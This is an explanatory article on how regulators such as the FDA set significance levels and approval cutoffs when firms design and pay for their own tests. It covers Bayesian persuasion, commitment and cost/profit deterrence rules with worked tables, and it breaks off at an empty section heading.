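# Setting approval thresholds and evidence standards when applicants design their own tests

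## The regulator, the applicant and the arithmetic of approval errors

Regulators often decide whether a firm may sell a product based on tests that the same firm designed, paid for and ran. Drug companies, for example, run clinical trials of their own drugs. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) gives two other examples, carmakers that run fuel-economy tests on new vehicles and sunscreen makers that pay laboratories to test their products. The regulator's main instrument is its evidence standard, which comprises its requirements for the test's design, the amount of data and the result. Setting that standard is more than a statistical problem because the applicant, the firm that seeks approval, reads the standard before deciding what to test and how.

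Suppose a firm has developed a drug for heart failure. The regulator has already said it will approve the drug if patients who take it do better in a controlled trial than patients who take a placebo, and if the difference is so large that a useless drug would reach it by luck no more than 2.5% of the time. The firm has some idea whether the drug works from laboratory results and a few small trials. It decides whether a large trial is worth the money and, if so, chooses the number and kind of patients, the length of follow-up and the outcome to measure. After the trial, the regulator approves or refuses the drug based on the result.

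Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, write this sequence down as a game:

1. The regulator publishes a threshold, which it may not change afterwards.
2. The firm, which has private information about how likely its drug is to work, decides whether to spend the cost of a trial.
3. The trial produces its evidence.
4. The regulator approves if the evidence clears the threshold.
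5. A firm that wins approval collects its reward.

The firm in this model decides only whether to test, because the trial's design is fixed. Real applicants also choose the design, which causes much of the difficulty. Economists call the ban on changing the threshold "commitment", and it helps the regulator because the applicant can plan its test around a rule it trusts.

### Drug trials and the FDA

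The standard example of such a regulator is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions about CDER* (CDER is its centre for drug review) explains that manufacturers submit full reports of their studies and the agency's reviewers analyse the data, but the agency does not test drugs itself. Testing in humans generally runs through three phases, which are defined in eCFR's *Phases of an investigation*, the online text of the federal regulation. Phase 1 gives the drug to roughly 20 to 80 people to learn how the body handles it and what side effects appear as the dose rises. Phase 2 looks for an effect in up to several hundred patients with the disease. Phase 3 enrols from several hundred to several thousand and gathers the evidence on benefit and risk needed for approval. FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, estimates that about 70% of drugs move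 on from Phase 1, 33% from Phase 2 and 25–30% from Phase 3, so six or seven of every hundred that start get through all three. A trial that the approval decision mainly rests on, usually a Phase 3 trial, is called a pivotal trial. How many of them an applicant needs has long been debated.

### Why the applicant runs the test

The obvious reason for having applicants run their own trials is cost. Oostrom puts the average cost of a late-stage trial at $35 million, and other estimates are much higher. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) cites an average of $255 million for total Phase 3 spending per drug. Few regulators could pay that for every candidate product, and it seems fair that the firm that stands to profit should bear the cost. The firm also knows the product best. It is the only supplier, has the animal data and early human results, and has worked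 out which dose to give to whom.

Cost alone does not determine who should design the test. Between the late 1950s and the 1980s, reformers and congressional leaders in the US proposed that a federal agency choose the researchers who design and run the later trials, or that the government run them itself. Under most of these proposals, the firm would still have paid. Industry opposition blocked them, according to *Independent Drug Testing to Ensure Drug Safety and Efficacy*. Rodwin argues in *Independent Clinical Trials to Test Drugs* (2012) that only such a reform would remove the conflict of interest. In Rodwin's view, hiring outside researchers is not enough because the firm picks them, pays them and receives their reports.

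The regulator wants effective drugs on the market and ineffective ones off it, while the applicant wants its own drug on the market. Their interests coincide when the drug works, since both lose if a good drug fails its trial. They conflict when the drug does not work, because approving it harms patients but still earns the firm money, less whatever the firm expects to lose from lawsuits and a damaged reputation.

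Oostrom compared trials that tested the same antidepressants and antipsychotics against the same rivals but had different funders. A drug looked 49% more effective when its own manufacturer sponsored the trial. Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in twelve of the fourteen trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in one of three with other funding. Most of the gap between funders arose because sponsors tended not to publish disappointing trials, and a regulator that sees every trial and its result avoids that part of the problem. Oostrom also found no evidence that sponsors tilted trial length, dosage or the mix of patients towards their own drugs. However, the comparison holds the rival drug constant, and Oostrom found separately that companies choose weaker rivals to test against, a design choice that full disclosure does not change.

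### Two kinds of error

A regulator can go wrong in two ways. A false approval lets through a product that lacks the property claimed for it, and a false rejection keeps out a product that has it. Two numbers describe how prone a test is to each:

- The **significance level** is the highest accepted probability that a product without the claimed property passes. In the heart-failure example it is 2.5%, or 0.025, which FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance, describes as common practice. The figure is one-sided: it counts only lucky results in the drug's favour.
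- **Power** is the probability that the test detects an effect of a stated size when the effect exists. With 80% power, one effective drug in five fails its trial.

Neither number gives the probability that a drug is effective. To calculate that, the regulator needs the prior probability, which is the probability before the trial that the drug is effective. The posterior probability is the probability that it is effective given the trial result.

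A significance level of 2.5% means that 2.5% of useless drugs pass. People often confuse this with the fraction of approved drugs that are useless, which can be far larger and depends on how many of the drugs entering trials are useless.

### The share of false approvals

Suppose 2,000 drugs each enter one trial, and each has a 10% prior probability of working. Then 200 of them work and 1,800 do not. With a significance level of 0.025 and 80% power, 45 of the ineffective drugs and 160 of the effective ones pass. The regulator approves 205 drugs, of which 45, or 22%, do not work. It also rejects 40 effective drugs.

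The general formula follows the same steps. A drug is useless and passes with probability (1 − prior) × level. It works and passes with probability prior × power. Those are the only two routes to approval, so:

share of false approvals = (1 − prior) × level ÷ [(1 − prior) × level + prior × power]

With the numbers above, the share of approved drugs that don't work is 0.0225 ÷ (0.0225 + 0.08), or about 22%, so the posterior probability that an approved drug works is about 78%. Shi and colleagues call this share the "Bayes false discovery rate", and *The quest for an optimal alpha* (2019) builds it from the same four outcomes, true and false positives and true and false negatives.

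Colquhoun (2014) made a version of this calculation well known in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*. That version also assumed that 10% of candidate drugs work and that power is 80%, but it used a level of 0.05 and found that a more alarming 36% of positive results were false. The gap between 36% and 22% comes mostly from counting false positives in both directions. The usual 0.05 is two-sided, so half of the false positives it allows are trials in which a useless drug looks worse than the placebo, and no regulator would approve a drug on that basis.

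The formula is easier to understand as odds. Before the trial, the odds that the drug works are 1 to 9. A pass multiplies them by power ÷ level, or 0.80 ÷ 0.025 = 32, which gives 32 to 9. The test's quality affects the odds only through that ratio, so a regulator can make an approval more trustworthy by lowering the level or raising the power. The table shows the result of each change. It assumes that the trial's estimate follows a normal distribution, and the 80% power is for the effect the firm planned for.

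| | Level 0.025, full-size trial (power 80%) | Level 0.025, half as many patients (power 51%) | Level 0.005, full-size trial (power 59%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of false approvals, prior 50% | 3% | 5% | 1% |
| Share of false approvals, prior 10% | 22% | 31% | 7% |
| Share of false approvals, prior 3% | 50% | 61% | 22% |
| Effective drugs rejected | 20% | 49% | 41% |

Tightening the significance level from 0.025 to 0.005 sharply cuts false approvals, whatever the prior probability that a drug works, but it also doubles the number of good drugs that fail if trials stay the same size. Restoring 80% power at the stricter level takes about 50% more patients. Where applicants pay for trials, the added cost may lead them to decide that a drug is no longer worth testing.

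The prior matters more than anything else in the table, but nobody knows it well. The 10% is an assumption, and it may be too low for late-stage trials. *Reproducibility and Statistical Methodology* (2026) cites a review of randomised trials in which new treatments beat standard ones 50–60% of the time, and also reports that about 30% of the trials run by SWOG, an American cancer research group, were positive. If trials with a level of 0.025 and 80% power pass 30% of the time, solving the formula for the prior gives about 35%, and about 5% of approvals would be false. *The failure of drug repurposing for COVID-19* (2022) considered much lower priors, between 0.025% and 3%, for existing drugs tried against the virus. Half of the passes would be false at a prior of 3%, and nearly all of them at 0.1%.

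The applicant usually has a better estimate than the regulator of the prior probability that a drug works, but has no reason to report it honestly. The prior also depends on the approval standard, because the standard affects which drugs firms choose to put into trials.

The formula simplifies by treating power as a single number. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) criticises this practice because power depends on the size of the effect. The full-size trial in the table has 80% power against the effect the firm planned for, but only about 29% against an effect half as large. A stated power of 80% is therefore hard to interpret without the effect size.

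The formula also averages over all passing results, from the overwhelming to the marginal. With the same 10% prior, a trial result that only just reaches the 0.025 threshold is only about five times as likely from an effective drug as from a useless one, so the posterior probability that the drug works is roughly 35%. That drug is probably useless, even though the average approved drug in this example probably works. Whether the regulator should still approve it depends on the stakes. If approving an effective drug brings a benefit B and approving a useless one does harm H, approval does more good than harm on average when the posterior probability exceeds H ÷ (H + B). At 35%, the benefit has to be nearly twice the harm.

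### What the regulator can set

A regulator that leaves testing to applicants can still set the approval cutoff, specify the test design, and require agreement on the protocol before the test begins.

The approval cutoff is the level of evidence or belief at which the regulator approves an application. It can be a significance level or a posterior probability. The FDA's 2026 draft treats the usual significance level of 0.025 as a starting point. It says that the chance that a finding of effectiveness is wrong depends on the prior, the power and the significance level, and that 0.025 may be too lax for a single trial when the prior is low. It also allows a looser level in some cases, based on considerations such as the severity of the disease and the lack of other treatments.

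Design requirements cover the control group, randomisation, the outcome, and the trial's length and size. Size matters through its effect on power, as the table shows. The other features keep the actual false positive rate at the stated significance level. The FDA gives the example of a trial in which patients can tell from the drug's effects that they are taking it, and the outcome is how far they walk in six minutes. They might walk further just because they are hopeful. If that raised a useless drug's chance of passing from 2.5% to 10%, then with a 10% prior and 80% power, more than half of approvals would be false, even though the stated significance level would still be 2.5%.

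Agreeing on the test in advance fixes what will count as success before anyone knows the result. Without that agreement, a firm could measure two unrelated outcomes and put forward the better one, and a useless drug would pass 4.9% of the time. Agreement also protects the applicant from spending tens of millions of dollars on a trial that the regulator later calls inadequate. The FDA urges firms to discuss their plans no later than the end of Phase 2, but its advice does not ordinarily bind them. It allows "wide latitude in clinical trial design", in the words of its guide to clinical research. A firm can go ahead with a design that the agency has criticised and learn at the final review whether the evidence is enough.

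## Committing to an approval cutoff before the tests are designed

Suppose that approving a bad product does as much harm as approving a good one does good. A regulator that judges each application on its merits will then approve whenever the posterior probability that the product is good reaches 0.5. This rule is sound for evidence that already exists, but it works badly when the applicant knows the rule before designing the test, because the applicant can choose a test whose passing result raises the probability to exactly 0.5.

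Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out in *Bayesian Persuasion* how much an applicant can gain this way. Their example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants the right verdict. Both start from a 30% probability that the defendant is guilty, and the judge convicts if the evidence raises that probability to at least 50%. The prosecutor chooses the investigation (whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order) and by law must report everything it turns up. If the investigation settled the question, the judge would convict 30% of defendants. Under the prosecutor's best investigation, the judge convicts 60%, even though the judge knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

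### Aiming a test at the cutoff

The same reasoning applies to an applicant and a regulator. Suppose the regulator approves whenever its posterior reaches a cutoff c, and the applicant can run any test for free as long as the regulator sees the result. The applicant's only constraint is that the posteriors a test can produce, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the prior. If the regulator expected a test to raise its belief on average, it should already hold the higher belief.

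Say the product passes with probability P. The posterior is at least c after a pass and at least zero after a fail, so the average is at least P × c. Since the average equals the prior:

P ≤ prior ÷ c

The applicant reaches this limit with a test that passes every good product and just enough bad ones that the regulator's posterior after a pass is exactly c. If a pass left the regulator more confident than c, the applicant could have let a few more bad products through and still gotten approval.

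With a prior of 0.3 and a cutoff of 0.5, P is 0.6, as in the prosecutor example. If the regulator gains 1 from each good approval and loses 1 from each bad one, its expected gain is P × (2c − 1). The table gives the result for several cutoffs.

| Approval cutoff | Bad products that pass the applicant's test | Approvals per 1,000 products | Bad products among them | Regulator's expected gain per product |
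|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 43% | 600 | 300 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 14% | 400 | 100 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 5% | 333 | 33 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0% | 300 | 0 | 0.3 |

At a cutoff of 0.5, the regulator does no better than if it refused every product without looking at tests, and the applicant gets all the value of the evidence. A stricter cutoff forces the applicant to run a more informative test. Since tests are free here, the regulator does best by requiring certainty.

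No real trial catches every good product, so the numbers are an extreme case. Kamenica and Gentzkow address this by defining a "good" product as one that would pass the most informative test available, and treating the applicant as choosing how much less informative to make that test. They also show that being allowed to withhold results doesn't help the applicant, provided that the results it reports are verifiable and the regulator knows which test it ran. A regulator that knows about every test can therefore still get evidence that is of no value to it.

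### Why the stricter rule needs commitment

Suppose the regulator announces a cutoff of 0.75. If an applicant arrives with a result of 0.5, refusing the product gains nothing over approving it. If the result is 0.55, approving it brings an expected gain of 0.1 that refusing would lose. The regulator's best decision at this point is to approve, even though the result is below the cutoff it announced.

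An applicant that foresees this will design its test for a posterior just above 0.5, and the regulator will again get the outcome in the first row of the table. The announced cutoff improves the tests only if applicants believe the regulator will turn down products that look worth approving. Those refusals harm patients who would, on average, have benefited from the products.

Assuming that tests are free overstates the case for a strict cutoff. Suppose approval is worth 10 to the applicant, a test that can meet a 0.75 cutoff costs 3, and a test that can meet a 0.9 cutoff costs 4. Under the 0.75 cutoff, the applicant wins approval 40% of the time, which is worth 4, so it pays 3 and runs the test. Under the 0.9 cutoff, it would win approval a third of the time, which is worth 3.3, less than the test costs. The applicant therefore doesn't run the test, and the regulator's gain drops from 0.2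 to zero.

The best cutoff therefore lies somewhere between indifference and certainty. If the cost of the test rises in a straight line from 3 to 4 between those two cutoffs, the applicant breaks even at about 0.84, where the regulator gains 0.24. The applicant won't run a test if the cutoff is any stricter. In practice the regulator doesn't know the break-even cutoff, and it varies among applicants, which is a reason to set the cutoff somewhat below the estimate. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013) extended the basic method to tests whose cost is proportional to how much uncertainty they are expected to remove.

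### When research comes in instalments

So far the applicant has run one test and accepted the verdict. But drug companies gather evidence over years, and can stop when the results look poor or carry on when a regulator is unconvinced. Henry and Ottaviani (2019) model this kind of research in *Research and the Approval Process*. Their benchmark comes from the statistician Abraham Wald, who in the 1940s studied one person who pays for data, watches the results come in and makes the final decision. That person's best plan is to set two limits on the posterior. They approve the product if the posterior reaches the upper limit, abandon it if the posterior falls to the lower one, and keep researching in between.

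Henry and Ottaviani divide the role of Wald's statistician between an applicant and a regulator. The applicant pays for the research and earns the same from approval whether or not the product is good. The regulator pays nothing for research, gains from approving good products and loses from approving bad ones. The applicant always controls the lower limit, since nobody can make it continue the research. Henry and Ottaviani compare three ways for the two sides to settle the upper limit.

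Under applicant authority, the applicant can apply only once, and the regulator must approve or reject based on the evidence it has. The applicant stops testing as soon as the posterior reaches the regulator's point of indifference, which is 0.5 in the running example. As research costs and the cost of delay shrink toward zero, the outcome approaches Kamenica and Gentzkow's.

If the regulator hasn't committed to a cutoff, it can turn the application down and wait for more evidence. It doesn't pay for that evidence, so it waits for a posterior well above 0.5, and its only reason to approve sooner is the loss from delaying a good product. The applicant expects testing to take longer and cost more, so it gives up sooner when early results are bad.

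Under regulator commitment, the regulator fixes the upper limit at the start. Henry and Ottaviani find that its best choice is stricter than under applicant authority but more lenient than with no commitment. In the one-test example, commitment instead let the regulator be stricter, because a refusal there was final and the regulator would otherwise be tempted to accept weak evidence. Here the applicant can collect more evidence after a refusal, so without commitment the regulator would be tempted to keep asking for more.

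The results below illustrate the trade-off using Henry and Ottaviani's model. The prior stays at 0.3, approval is still worth 10 to the applicant, and the cost of delay is ignored. The cost of research is set so that an applicant facing a cutoff of 0.75 spends about 1.3 on average.

| Approval cutoff | Posterior at which the applicant gives up | Products approved | Good products abandoned | Regulator's expected gain |
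|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 56% | 6% | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.08 | 33% | 17% | 0.166 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 24% | 27% | 0.195 |
| 0.95 | 0.13 | 21% | 33% | 0.190 |
| 0.99 | 0.17 | 16% | 47% | 0.158 |

The regulator does best with a cutoff of about 0.9. With a higher cutoff, it loses more from good products whose applicants quit early than it gains by keeping out bad ones. But a regulator that couldn't commit would keep asking for evidence after the posterior reached 0.9, because a little more would do it no harm and might prevent a mistake. The same would be true at 0.95 and at 0.99, so an applicant that expected this would not start testing. When delay hurts the regulator, it stops asking for evidence before it is certain, but still later than would be best for it.

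The best committed cutoff also rises with the prior. An applicant with a promising product is less likely to quit, so the regulator can set a stricter cutoff. An applicant with a less promising product needs a more lenient one as encouragement to keep testing. This is hard to reconcile with a single published standard for every product. It also gives the regulator a reason to regret its commitment, because after good early results it would prefer a higher cutoff than the one it announced.

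Without commitment, the outcome is less certain than this account suggests. Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2021), in *Keeping the Listener Engaged*, point out that Henry and Ottaviani's applicant must either continue researching or abandon the product. If it could pause and wait, many outcomes would be possible, depending on what each side expected of the other. In their own model, where the listener also bears a cost and can walk away at any time, the outcomes range from no research to nearly full disclosure. A believable rule therefore also helps both sides know which outcome to expect.

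### When applicant authority does better

The regulator and the applicant both prefer commitment to no commitment, because the regulator chooses the cutoff it likes best and the applicant faces a lower cutoff than it would without commitment. When research is free and delay costs nothing, commitment is also clearly better than applicant authority, because it leads to full information, while applicant authority lets through too many bad products. Henry and Ottaviani show that once research is expensive enough, applicant authority produces more total welfare, which they define as the regulator's gains plus the applicant's profits, minus the cost of research.

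A strict cutoff can leave the regulator and applicant worse off in total for two reasons. Applicants always abandon research too early from society's point of view, and a strict cutoff makes this worse. The regulator also ignores the applicant's profit and research costs, so it insists on evidence that costs more than it is worth to the two sides together. In the one-test example, suppose approval is worth 0.5 to the applicant, in the same units as the regulator's gains and losses. Before research costs, the two sides' combined payoff is 0.3 at a cutoff of 0.5 and 0.4 at a cutoff of 0.75. If the better test costs over 0.1 more than the weaker one, the lenient cutoff gives the higher total after research costs.

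This result depends heavily on counting a dollar of company profit the same as a dollar of benefit to patients. Under applicant authority, the regulator gains nothing from the research, so an agency whose job is to protect patients would not choose that arrangement, however expensive trials were.

Henry and Ottaviani also consider a regulator that counts profits and research costs. Such a regulator never gains by handing over the decision if it can commit to a cutoff. It sometimes commits to a stricter cutoff than it would apply without commitment, because a high price for the product would otherwise lead the applicant to run trials that are worth more to the company than to anyone else. It does best to block research on very unpromising products altogether. Henry and Ottaviani compare this to the FDA's power to stop human trials before they start. In 2013 the agency received 1,410 applications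 to begin such trials, put 8.9% on hold, and later let about half of the held trials go ahead.

Henry and Ottaviani match their three arrangements to stages in American drug regulation. In the early twentieth century, companies could sell what they liked, and doctors decided whether the evidence was good enough. A 1938 law, passed after a toxic medicine killed more than 100 people, required companies to submit safety data before selling a drug, and the FDA gradually gained the power to ask for more. After the thalidomide disaster, amendments in 1962 let the agency set standards for each stage of testing, which Henry and Ottaviani treat as commitment. The match is loose because each change was a response to scandal rather than a choice between economic models.

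### Cutoffs that move during testing

The weakness of a fixed cutoff is that an applicant whose results are bad enough will quit testing when the regulator would still have liked more evidence. McClellan (2022), in *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms*, studies which approval rule the regulator should choose if it can commit to one that depends on how the testing has gone.

The answer is to hold the cutoff steady until the applicant is about to quit, and then lower it just enough to keep the applicant going. The cutoff stays there unless results sink to a new low, in which case it falls again, until at some point the regulator lets the applicant give up. In the example above, with a cutoff of 0.9, the applicant quits when the posterior falls to 0.11. If the regulator has promised to lower the cutoff to 0.75 at that point, the applicant doesn't quit until the posterior falls to 0.08, and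 about one in twenty products that fall to 0.11 still wins approval. The regulator's expected gain rises from 0.195 to 0.212.

That is a modest improvement. As a side effect, products approved after a long time are more likely to be bad than products approved quickly, because they faced a lower cutoff.

McClellan sees something like this in the FDA's willingness to let a company run another trial after a failed one. If the second trial has to meet the same standard as the first, the overall standard has fallen, because the failure counts against the drug and success in the second trial only partly cancels it. Repeated attempts also give a useless drug more chances to pass, which is the usual statistical objection to them. In McClellan's model, the regulator knows this and accepts it in exchange for more research. McClellan's other example is the FDA's 2018 proposal to drop one of the criteria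 for a successful Alzheimer's trial after many drugs had failed. McClellan acknowledges that this example fits less well, because the failures were of different drugs from different companies.

The rule changes if the applicant knows more about its product than the regulator does. The regulator would like to offer a lower cutoff to applicants with good prospects, but then every applicant would claim to have them. McClellan's solution is a fast track. An applicant that says its prospects are good starts with a low cutoff. If its results fall below a set level, it is removed from the fast track and faces a higher cutoff than before, which then falls slowly if results keep getting worse. An applicant with weaker prospects is more likely to face this penalty, so it prefers the ordinary route to exaggerating.

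The FDA's expedited programmes for serious diseases have some of these features. They require less evidence at first, and the agency can remove a drug that stops looking promising. But the programmes select drugs by medical need, whereas the model's fast track selects applicants by how confident they are. McClellan suggests extending the idea beyond serious diseases, but nobody has shown that it would sort applicants as well in practice as it does in the model.

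Who should pay for trials also depends on whether the applicant knows more than the regulator. A higher testing cost for the applicant always hurts the regulator when both know the same things, but it can help when the applicant knows more, because only an applicant that believes in its product will pay it.

### Withdrawal and liability after approval

An approval is less risky if the regulator can reverse it. If prompt withdrawal would halve the harm from a bad approval, the point of indifference in the running example falls from 0.5 to 0.33. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani studied the whole sequence in *Regulation with Experimentation* (2018, published in *Management Science* in 2022). The firm does research, the regulator approves the product, more evidence arrives from the market, and the product comes off sale if that evidence is bad enough. Courts may also make the firm pay for harm.

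Their main finding is that the right cutoff depends on how much of a good product's benefit the firm fails to capture. When this uncaptured benefit is large, as with a vaccine that also protects people who never took it, the firm has too little reason to do research. The regulator should then encourage research by setting both the approval and the withdrawal standards below the level that would be ideal if it controlled the research itself. It should also shield the firm from liability, which would discourage research further.

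When the firm captures most of the benefit and bears little of the harm, it has too much reason to test unpromising products. A regulator with no other tool should set stricter standards for approval and withdrawal. If liability is available, the regulator can keep both standards at their ideal levels and rely on the prospect of lawsuits to discourage the excess research.

Henry and colleagues argue that this fits how different industries work. Aircraft makers face heavy liability and fairly light certification. The Boeing 737 MAX, for example, was certified 394 days after its first flight. Drug makers face long trials and, they say, rarely pay for harm. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments sped up vaccine approval and promised manufacturers legal protection, much like the best policy in the model for a product with very large outside benefits.

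Court rulings fit the theory less well. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal approval protects makers of medical devices from liability claims, but in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) it denied drug makers the same protection. Under the theory, protection should go to the products with larger outside benefits, and it isn't obvious that those are devices rather than drugs.

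Lowering the cutoff because approval can be withdrawn works only if the regulator learns about harm in time and acts on it. Henry and colleagues note that monitoring drugs already on the market is difficult. Reversal can also be expensive. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study activities that are costly to undo and ask when a regulator should promise not to reopen its decision.

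### What makes the commitment credible

Most of these results hold only if the applicant believes the regulator will keep to its rule. The one-test example shows roughly how reliable the regulator has to be. Suppose it announces a cutoff of 0.75, but applicants think it may accept 0.5. If tests are free, applicants do better by aiming for 0.5 only when the regulator accepts it more than two-thirds of the time. But weaker tests are usually cheaper. If the test that reaches 0.5 costs 1 and the test that reaches 0.75 costs 3, aiming for 0.5 is better once the regulator accepts it more than a third of the time.

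Applicants also have to believe that a passing result will be enough. The test that reaches 0.75 costs 3 and brings an expected 4, so an applicant who sees more than a one-in-four chance that the regulator will refuse a passing result won't run it. The regulator can therefore lose evidence by being unpredictably strict as well as by being lenient.

A statute is the hardest commitment to break, but it tends to be vague. The 1962 amendments required "substantial evidence" that a drug works. In an early draft of *Research and the Approval Process*, Henry and Ottaviani (2014) observed that Congress could have chosen stronger wording, such as "preponderance of evidence". They thought the FDA had committed itself to a procedure more than to a standard, and that commitment to a standard was hard to achieve in practice. Their 2019 article instead describes the modern agency as committing to a standard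 before research starts, for example by defining the margin of error. Both descriptions are partly true, since the law fixes the kind of evidence and leaves the agency to decide how much is enough.

Published guidance can supply the missing number, as the FDA's 2026 draft does with its usual significance level. The draft's flexibility about that level is reasonable because the best cutoff differs between products. This flexibility does less damage if the guidance specifies beforehand which facts will justify a departure, such as the severity of the disease, because an applicant can check those facts before it designs the trial. If the regulator decides on an exception after seeing the result, the applicant has to design the trial while guessing which cutoff will apply. A written agreement on a trial's protocol also reduces the guesswork, but only for that trial.

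McClellan argues that the FDA can keep its promises because it deals with so many drugs. If it broke its rule for one of them, companies would stop trusting the rule and later trials would suffer, so the agency has a reason to keep it. This argument is plausible for an agency with a long public record and a steady flow of applications. It is much weaker for a new regulator, or for a type of product with only a handful of applicants, because companies have little record to judge by and a broken rule would harm few later trials. The argument also depends on today's officials caring about trials that will finish after they have left.

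The pressure to make an exception is strongest when a product narrowly misses the cutoff. The patients who want the product are easy to identify, while the weaker tests that later applicants run because of the exception are hard to trace back to it. Outsiders may not even be able to tell whether the regulator has broken a rule. The change to the Alzheimer's criteria could be the planned leniency that McClellan recommends or a retreat under pressure, and companies deciding how hard to test their next drug would draw different lessons from each. The regulator can remove that ambiguity by announcing in advance when it will lower the cutoff.

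Some approval rules depend less than others on the regulator keeping its word. McClellan shows that when the applicant has no private information, a regulator that is free to change its mind can still maintain the falling cutoff. When the applicant has private information, the regulator does need to commit, because it has to hold an applicant that drops out of the fast track to a higher cutoff than it would by then prefer. If it relents, applicants with poor products have no reason to stay out of the fast track.

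## Setting the significance level from the applicant's costs and profits

The cutoffs discussed so far depend on a prior that the regulator often can't estimate. The regulator can set the standard without a prior by ensuring that testing a useless product loses money on average, so an applicant who knows its product is useless never applies.

### The cost/profit rule

Suppose an applicant knows that its drug does nothing. Its chance of passing a trial anyway is the significance level. If "profit" means what approval is worth before subtracting the cost of the trial, the applicant can expect to get back level × profit. It stays away if that is less than the trial costs, which means:

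level < cost ÷ profit

Tetenov (2016) derived this rule in *An economic theory of statistical testing*. Bates and colleagues illustrate it with a $10 million trial that passes 5% of useless drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with a useless drug expects to get back $5 million, so it would lose $5 million on average and doesn't run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company expects to get back $50 million, so it would gain $40 million on average.

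In the smaller market, only companies with effective drugs apply, so every approved drug works. In the larger market, companies with useless drugs apply too. If they bring 2,000 useless drugs and there are 100 effective ones, regulators make 100 false approvals and 80 correct ones, so 56% of approved drugs are useless. Cutting the significance level to 0.5% would turn the average gain of $40 million from testing a useless drug into a loss of $5 million. Companies would then stop testing useless drugs, whereas the usual calculation of approval errors assumes that the same drugs are tested whatever the level.

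Tetenov justifies the rule for a regulator that has no prior and wants to protect itself against the worst case. If applicants submitted products regardless of the standard, this regulator would have to refuse everything, because any test lets some bad products through and in the worst case all of them are bad. When applicants pay for their own tests, the regulator can do better by setting the significance level at cost ÷ profit. Applicants with harmful products then gain nothing by testing, so the regulator's worst outcome is zero. A stricter level would reject more good products without adding protection against applicants who know their products are bad.

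The same argument is also a reason for strict levels, which are otherwise hard to justify. Tetenov (2017), in *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, calculates that weighing the two kinds of error against each other leads to a 5% level only if a false approval is 19 times as bad as a false rejection. If large mistakes count for more than small ones, it must be 102 times as bad.

A regulator with a prior would choose a significance level looser than cost ÷ profit, accepting a few slightly harmful products to approve more good ones. Its best level approaches cost ÷ profit as the share of bad products among those applicants could propose approaches 100%. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, argues that it is often reasonable to assume nearly all possible proposals are bad, since anyone can think up bad ideas in almost unlimited numbers.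 The regulator can't check this assumption in its own records, because its current standard already keeps those ideas out.

*Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate of 30,000 abandoned candidates for every drug that enters Phase 3. Companies are unlikely to gamble on a Phase 3 trial for most of these, because they would have to pay for the earlier phases first. They have more reason to gamble on a drug that has just done badly in Phase 2, because they have only Phase 3 left to pay for.

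### Does the FDA's standard deter useless drugs?

Bates and colleagues apply the rule to three simplified versions of the FDA's practice. The first requires two successful trials, each at a level of 2.5%. The second requires one successful trial at 0.5%. In the third, the company runs two trials at 2.5% and wins approval if either succeeds. The third is less strict than the FDA normally is, but the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one trial that succeeded and one that didn't. The table shows what a company would gain or lose on average by testing a drug it knew to be useless, if the trials cost $50 million in total.

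| Requirement | Chance that a useless drug passes | Approval worth $1 billion | Approval worth $10 billion | Approval worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two trials, both succeed | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
| One trial at a stricter level | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | +$450 million |
| Two trials, either succeeds | 4.94% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

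The company breaks even at a profit of $80 billion under the first requirement, $10 billion under the second and about $1 billion under the third. Requiring two successful trials therefore deters nearly every company, while the laxest requirement fails to deter one that expects an ordinary commercial success. Bates and colleagues therefore warn against proposals to loosen the standard based only on the harm that each kind of error does to patients. One such proposal would allow significance levels from 1% to 30%, depending on the disease.

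Tetenov estimates that, for an average drug, a significance level of up to about 15% is enough to deter applicants from testing drugs they know are ineffective. This is the average cost of Phase 3 trials ($119.2 million) divided by the average profit from an approved drug ($802 million). A trial cost of $50 million and a profit of $10 billion would give a limit of 0.5%, which is 30 times stricter. The lower trial cost accounts for a factor of 2.4 and the higher profit for a factor of 12.5.

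Both sets of assumptions are defensible, because Tetenov asks what would deter the average company, while Bates and colleagues ask whether any company would find it worthwhile to bluff. Profits for individual drugs weren't available to Tetenov, so the $802 million is the average research spending per approved drug, which an earlier study of the industry had found to be about equal to average profits. Bates and colleagues choose a low trial cost because a bluffing company would run the smallest trial it could, and they look at the most profitable drugs because those are the most tempting. Tetenov's significance level falls to 2.7% for drugs in the top tenth by sales, which earn about 5.5 times the average.

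The $100 billion column probably overstates the danger, however. It is based on the total sales of the biggest-selling drugs, before subtracting the cost of making and marketing them, and the money arrives over decades. Tetenov notes that costs and profits should both be discounted to the start of the trial. At 11% a year, the cost of capital in the industry study, a dollar earned twelve years after the trial begins is worth 29 cents. If that were the average delay, the $100 billion would be worth $29 billion, and a company that had to pass two trials with a useless drug would lose $32 million on average instead of gaining $13 million. With a single trial at 0.5%, testing a useless drug would still be profitable on average.

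The rule also means the standard should vary with the market. A drug for a common disease should face a stricter significance level than an equally promising drug for a rare one, because approval is worth more. The US Orphan Drug Act reduces the cost of testing drugs for rare diseases and increases the profit from selling them. Tetenov describes it as a way to adjust incentives when the regulator is tied to conventional significance levels. The lower cost and higher profit make bluffing more attractive, so a subsidised drug needs a stricter level than it would without the subsidy.

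### Applicants who are unsure

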